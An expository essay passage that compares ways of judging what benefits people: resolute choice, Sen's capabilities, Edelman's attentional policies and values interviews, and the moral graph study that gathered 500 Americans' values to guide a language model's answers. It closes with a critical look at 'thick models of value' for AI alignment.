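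In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches tries to settle such cases by asking what Joe is committed to. If Joe has a stable commitment to his health, approves of it on reflection and has made a plan to eat well, then choices that fit the plan are evidence of what benefits him. DesRoches recommends McClennen's resolute choice for keeping to the plan. Joe could instead drink a litre of water before lunch to reduce his craving for cake, but he can avoid that discomfort by simply sticking to his plan. This works if Joe's commitment covers the case. If he is also committed to enjoying himself now and then, he still has to decide whether today is one of those occasions. DesRoches accepts that his account doesn't apply to every choice.

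The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a more cautious method, which relies on comparisons that hold in every relevant context. Suppose a woman would give up at most $3 for the mug when choosing between it and money, but would want at least $7 to sell it. We can conclude that the mug is worth more to her than $2 and less than $8, but her choices don't settle how it compares with $5. This method avoids guessing which answer is the mistake, but we may learn very little about what benefits her, and we still have to decide which contexts are relevant.

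### What people are able to do and be

From 1979 onwards, Sen argued that we should assess how well someone's life is going by what she is able to do and be, rather than by her preferences. He used the term "functionings" for the things a person does and is, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of her community. Her "capability" is the set of combinations of functionings she could achieve. A woman who fasts for religious reasons may be as hungry as one who can't afford food, but only the first has the capability to be well nourished.

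Sen chose not to rely on preferences partly because people adapt to hardship. Someone who has been poor all her life may learn to want little and so get most of what she wants. If we measured only how far her preferences were satisfied, we would miss how few opportunities she has.

Capabilities often give only a partial ordering, because people can reasonably disagree about how much each functioning matters. Suppose we score what three women are able to achieve in health and in community life, and everyone agrees that the weight on health should be somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6:

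| | Health | Community life | Total when health has weight 0.4 | Total when health has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Bela | 6 | 4 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Chitra | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

Asha and Chitra are both better off than Bela at every acceptable weight, even though Bela is healthier than Chitra. Asha and Chitra remain unranked relative to each other. This is mathematically the same as the student's set of utility functions, except that the weights reflect what people can agree on in public discussion instead of one person's unsettled preferences. Comparing capabilities can be harder still, because one woman may have many moderately good options and another a single excellent one.

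Sen thinks a partial ordering is often enough, since we don't need to rank Asha against Chitra to see that Bela should get help first. Governments often want a complete ranking anyway. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen helped create, produces one by giving health, education and income equal weight, but the equal weights hide the disagreement about how much each matters.

Someone also has to decide which functionings to include. Sen declined to fix a list and left the question to public discussion, while the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten central capabilities. Even a good list doesn't show which opportunities a particular woman cares about. She may be able to join a choir, a church and a political party, but find only one worth her time.

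### Deciding what to look for

Edelman tries to find out what people care about by looking at what they pay attention to before they choose. At a meeting, he may choose between making a joke and keeping quiet, but he only has a joke to make because he has been looking for one. He calls this an attentional policy, meaning a policy of looking for certain things in a certain kind of situation. Someone buying a coat might look for a low price or for durability, and someone meeting new people might look for chances to be open about her feelings.

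Attentional policies share some of the advantages that choices have as evidence of what benefits a person. They are specific enough to distinguish two people who both say they value honesty. One may notice what she feels and let it show, while the other watches for false impressions her words could give. Attentional policies also involve sacrifices, because nobody can look for everything at once. And an interviewer can check them to some extent. A woman who really looks for chances to be open should be able to describe several recent ones, including some she didn't take. She should also know when her policy doesn't apply, such as when giving directions to a stranger.

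People adopt some of these policies only as a means to something else. A driver watches the road so that she won't crash. Edelman calls this an instrumental judgement. Someone else may decide to be honest with her friends because she has come to see honesty as part of a good friendship. He calls this a constitutive judgement, because it is about what belongs to a whole rather than what causes a result. Her honesty may also make her friends more helpful, but she treats this as a sign that honesty belongs in friendship, rather than as her whole reason for being honest.

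Edelman proposes several questions that an interviewer can use to tell these judgements apart:

| Question | Watching the road | Being honest with friends |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this a wise policy? | One clear purpose, to avoid a crash | Many loosely connected reasons, with more to discover |
| Would you drop it if you could get the same benefits without it? | Yes | No |
| Would you let a machine or a clone do it for you? | Yes | No |
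| Do you keep checking whether it is working? | Yes | No, the honesty itself has her full attention |

He has found that the answers almost always agree, although he reports no data on this. He proposes calling a person's constitutive policies their values, and he calls a choice meaningful if it expresses those values.

### Janet's job

Edelman's main example is Janet, who takes a job at a company he calls Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says it is the only way her children can eat, that she would feel crushing guilt if she refused, and that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. On a revealed-preference account, all we need to know is that she prefers this job to her other options.

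An interviewer would first use the questions above to check whether taking responsibility is one of Janet's values, and then ask which other options Janet considered. If Janet had been looking for ways to take responsibility, she would probably have considered many kinds, perhaps including moving in with relatives or retraining. If she had been looking for any job that would feed her children, her list would have been much narrower. In that case, Edelman thinks, her choice reveals more about her difficult situation than about her values. If she has a preference at all, it is for a situation where she could choose by her values.

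Edelman suggests that economists and recommender systems (programs that select what people see online) should count only meaningful choices as evidence of benefit. A company could then no longer appear to benefit people just by leaving them no alternative. When a choice isn't meaningful, we could also ask the person whether she wishes her options had been different, though he isn't sure how to include her answer in a measure of welfare.

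The proposal has a serious problem when all the options are bad but some are worse than others. If Janet's employer closes, her children may go hungry, and a measure that ignored her choice of the job would miss this loss. The interview questions test whether she values the search for a job in itself, not how much she values what the job provides. She would happily let a clone look for work, but this doesn't mean she cares less about feeding her children than a wit cares about his jokes. Edelman's method therefore seems better for finding out how Janet would like to live than for measuring how much a particular change would help her. Sen's capabilities are a better guide for food and medicine.

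Edelman also admits that describing one's values takes more introspection and skill with words than choosing does, and that information about values is much harder to verify than choices are. He did not propose using his interviews at the scale that economists or recommender systems would need. The appendix to his 2021 draft was meant to contain a sample interview, but it has only a note that this was still "to be done".

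### Five hundred interviews

Language models later made it possible to conduct many such interviews. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. They wanted to find values that could guide a language model's answers to difficult questions. OpenAI funded the work, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial.

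Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and someone asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The study then had four stages:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider when answering. If she gave a slogan or a rule, it asked about choices she had made herself, or about someone she admired, and what she or that person had paid attention to.
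2. The chatbot summarised her answers on a "values card", with a title and a short list of things to attend to. If someone else had already produced an equivalent card, she saw that one instead.
3. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one card to another. Each participant read three of these and judged whether the person in the story had become wiser.
4. If most participants who judged a move agreed that it was a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. Each arrow applied only in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

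They call the result a moral graph. One value counts as wiser than another in a context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This may be because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it with other concerns. In the homework case, participants agreed that moving from "inspiring discipline" to "igniting curiosity" was a gain in wisdom, because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity serves that aim better. Participants found no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, so those two are unranked in the graph.

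To find the wisest values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A card scores highly if it improves on other cards that score highly. In the usual version, up to a constant factor, the score of a card v is

score(v) = 1 + 0.85 · Σ score(u) / n(u),

where the sum runs over the cards u with an arrow to v, and n(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. Here is a small invented example:

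| Card | Arrows from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | None | 1 |
| Good marks | None | 1 |
| Discipline | Obedience, good marks | 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.7 |
| Curiosity | Discipline | 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 ≈ 3.3 |

Discipline has more arrows pointing to it, but curiosity wins because it improves on a card that improves on two others. This assumes that "wiser than" is transitive, so that curiosity is also wiser than obedience. Klingefjord and colleagues think their results support this for a single step, but say transitivity needs more research.

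### What the participants agreed to

The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants, and the typical participant took 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. This suggests that people's judgements of wisdom fit together, though with so few arrows there were few places for a cycle to form.

About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well. The researchers also ran two discussions on Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on them. Participants rated the moral graph higher than the Pol.is discussions on every question about fairness and trust that the researchers compared. Participants who began with slogans were as likely as others to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

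There was also some evidence that the method can identify relevant experience. Among 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As the researchers added more people's judgements, this value rose to the top of the PageRank scores but fell slightly in a simple vote count. We would hope to see this if experience leads to wisdom, but the result covers only one value in one scenario.

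For the most often cited result, the researchers showed participants their own value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position. Again, 89% said yes. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe this as participants endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own, but participants could consider the position fair without agreeing that the other value was wiser.

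One published interview also shows how hard it is to know what a participant has endorsed. A woman began by saying abortion would be murder. After several questions about her own life, the chatbot offered her a card called "religious adherence", an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, because she thought it would be wrong to encourage anyone to follow another religion. The chatbot replied that the card was about how ChatGPT would interact with her. She agreed, again "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview. But the graph is meant to guide a model's answers to everyone, and her restriction doesn't appear on the card.

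The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might also sway participants, and they instructed GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A study could test for this influence by showing some people a story about moving from discipline to curiosity, and others an equally persuasive story about the reverse move. If majorities in both groups saw a gain in wisdom, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than the participants' values.

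Klingefjord and colleagues list other limits. They don't know whether the method would work in countries with very different cultures. Some conflicts are about power and may have no wiser value that both sides can accept. The best values for a person giving advice may not be the best ones for a machine. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so participants could judge the graph but not the behavior of a model trained on it. A funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support research projects, sets out a plan to train one within four to six months.

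It is also unclear how much we can learn about benefit from the study. Participants said what ChatGPT should consider when it advises someone else, so they were evaluating advice. We would need separate evidence that people who receive such advice are better off.

### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, present the moral graph as one example of a broader approach, which they call thick models of value. The name comes from thick evaluative concepts, and the approach covers any model that represents values in a structured way and meets three requirements:

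- It should resist distortion, by distinguishing lasting values from passing fads, addictions and the effects of social pressure.
- It should represent values and norms that people share, such as trust within a community, as well as what individuals want for themselves.
- It should generalise, by including enough of the reasons behind a value to guide decisions in new situations.

They argue that preferences meet none of these requirements well. If a man puts his career before his family, his choice looks the same whether he is ambitious or afraid of what his colleagues will think. As with the polite guest, a ranking leaves out the reasons that would guide him in a new situation. And a utility function can reward someone for bowing to a host, but it doesn't represent the fact that people in her community bow to show respect.

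Economists can exclude choices that people make when they are addicted or misinformed. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must first decide what counts as addiction or full information, and that a preference ordering can't settle this. Infante and colleagues found the same difficulty in purification and therefore criticise the search for true preferences, whereas Edelman and colleagues want to state openly which theory of value they are using.

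People can also write their values down in ordinary language, as AI companies do when they give a language model a list of principles. Edelman and colleagues think this is too loose. Suppose a student asks a model that has been told to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give her the answers, refuse so that she learns the material, or explain the ideas without answering the questions. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which of these is right, and the model may interpret it differently next time. Text can also contain anything, including political slogans and statements as vague as "The AI should be fun", which members of the public produced in an earlier exercise.

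This criticism also applies to the moral graph, though less strongly. A values card is text too, so a person or a language model has to interpret it. "Signs of genuine curiosity" is more specific than "be helpful", and the graph specifies the context in which it applies, but two readers could still disagree about whether a particular answer encourages curiosity.

The approach responds to a real weakness in AI research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on giving AI systems human values, and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. But this doesn't show that thick models would do better. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. Many of their examples are proposals, such as an assistant that asks what a user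 means by "healthy living" before optimising her blood test results.

### Who decides what counts as a value?

One objection to thick models is that their designers decide what people are allowed to value. Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which constrains how we can speak without determining what we say. They also point out that people who model values as preferences make similar decisions less openly. There are infinitely many pairs of options to ask about, so a researcher who wants to learn about someone's integrity has to know which few questions would reveal it.

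That is a fair reply, but the form of a value sometimes affects its content. Edelman's definition excludes social visions, his term for ideas about how everyone should live. The woman who thought abortion was murder was mainly concerned about the unborn child, but her card was about helping users follow their religion. A defender could say the card gives people who disagree about abortion something they can all accept. But the woman might reasonably answer that they can accept it because the interview left out what they disagree about.

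Sugden's question about attention arises here too. Joe may look for healthy food when he is thinking about his weight, and for small pleasures when he is in the cafeteria. Both policies could pass Edelman's tests, since Joe wouldn't want a clone to eat the cake for him. Edelman can allow this more easily than a theory of purified preferences can, because he expects people to have different values in different contexts. But if Joe has to say which policy is wiser at lunchtime, his answer may depend on whether the interviewer has just asked him about his health or about his favourite meals. Infante and colleagues note that people's judgements of how satisfied they are with their lives also depend on what they are thinking about at the time.

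A good question can remind someone of what she cares about, so an interviewer's influence doesn't always distort her answers. To tell whether it has, researchers could interview the same people again some weeks later, with a different interviewer and the questions in a different order. They could also show people the advice a model gives based on their values cards, and ask whether they wanted it to give that advice. A choice can be misleading about what benefits someone, but at least we know that she made it, whereas a values card depends on both the person and the interviewer.
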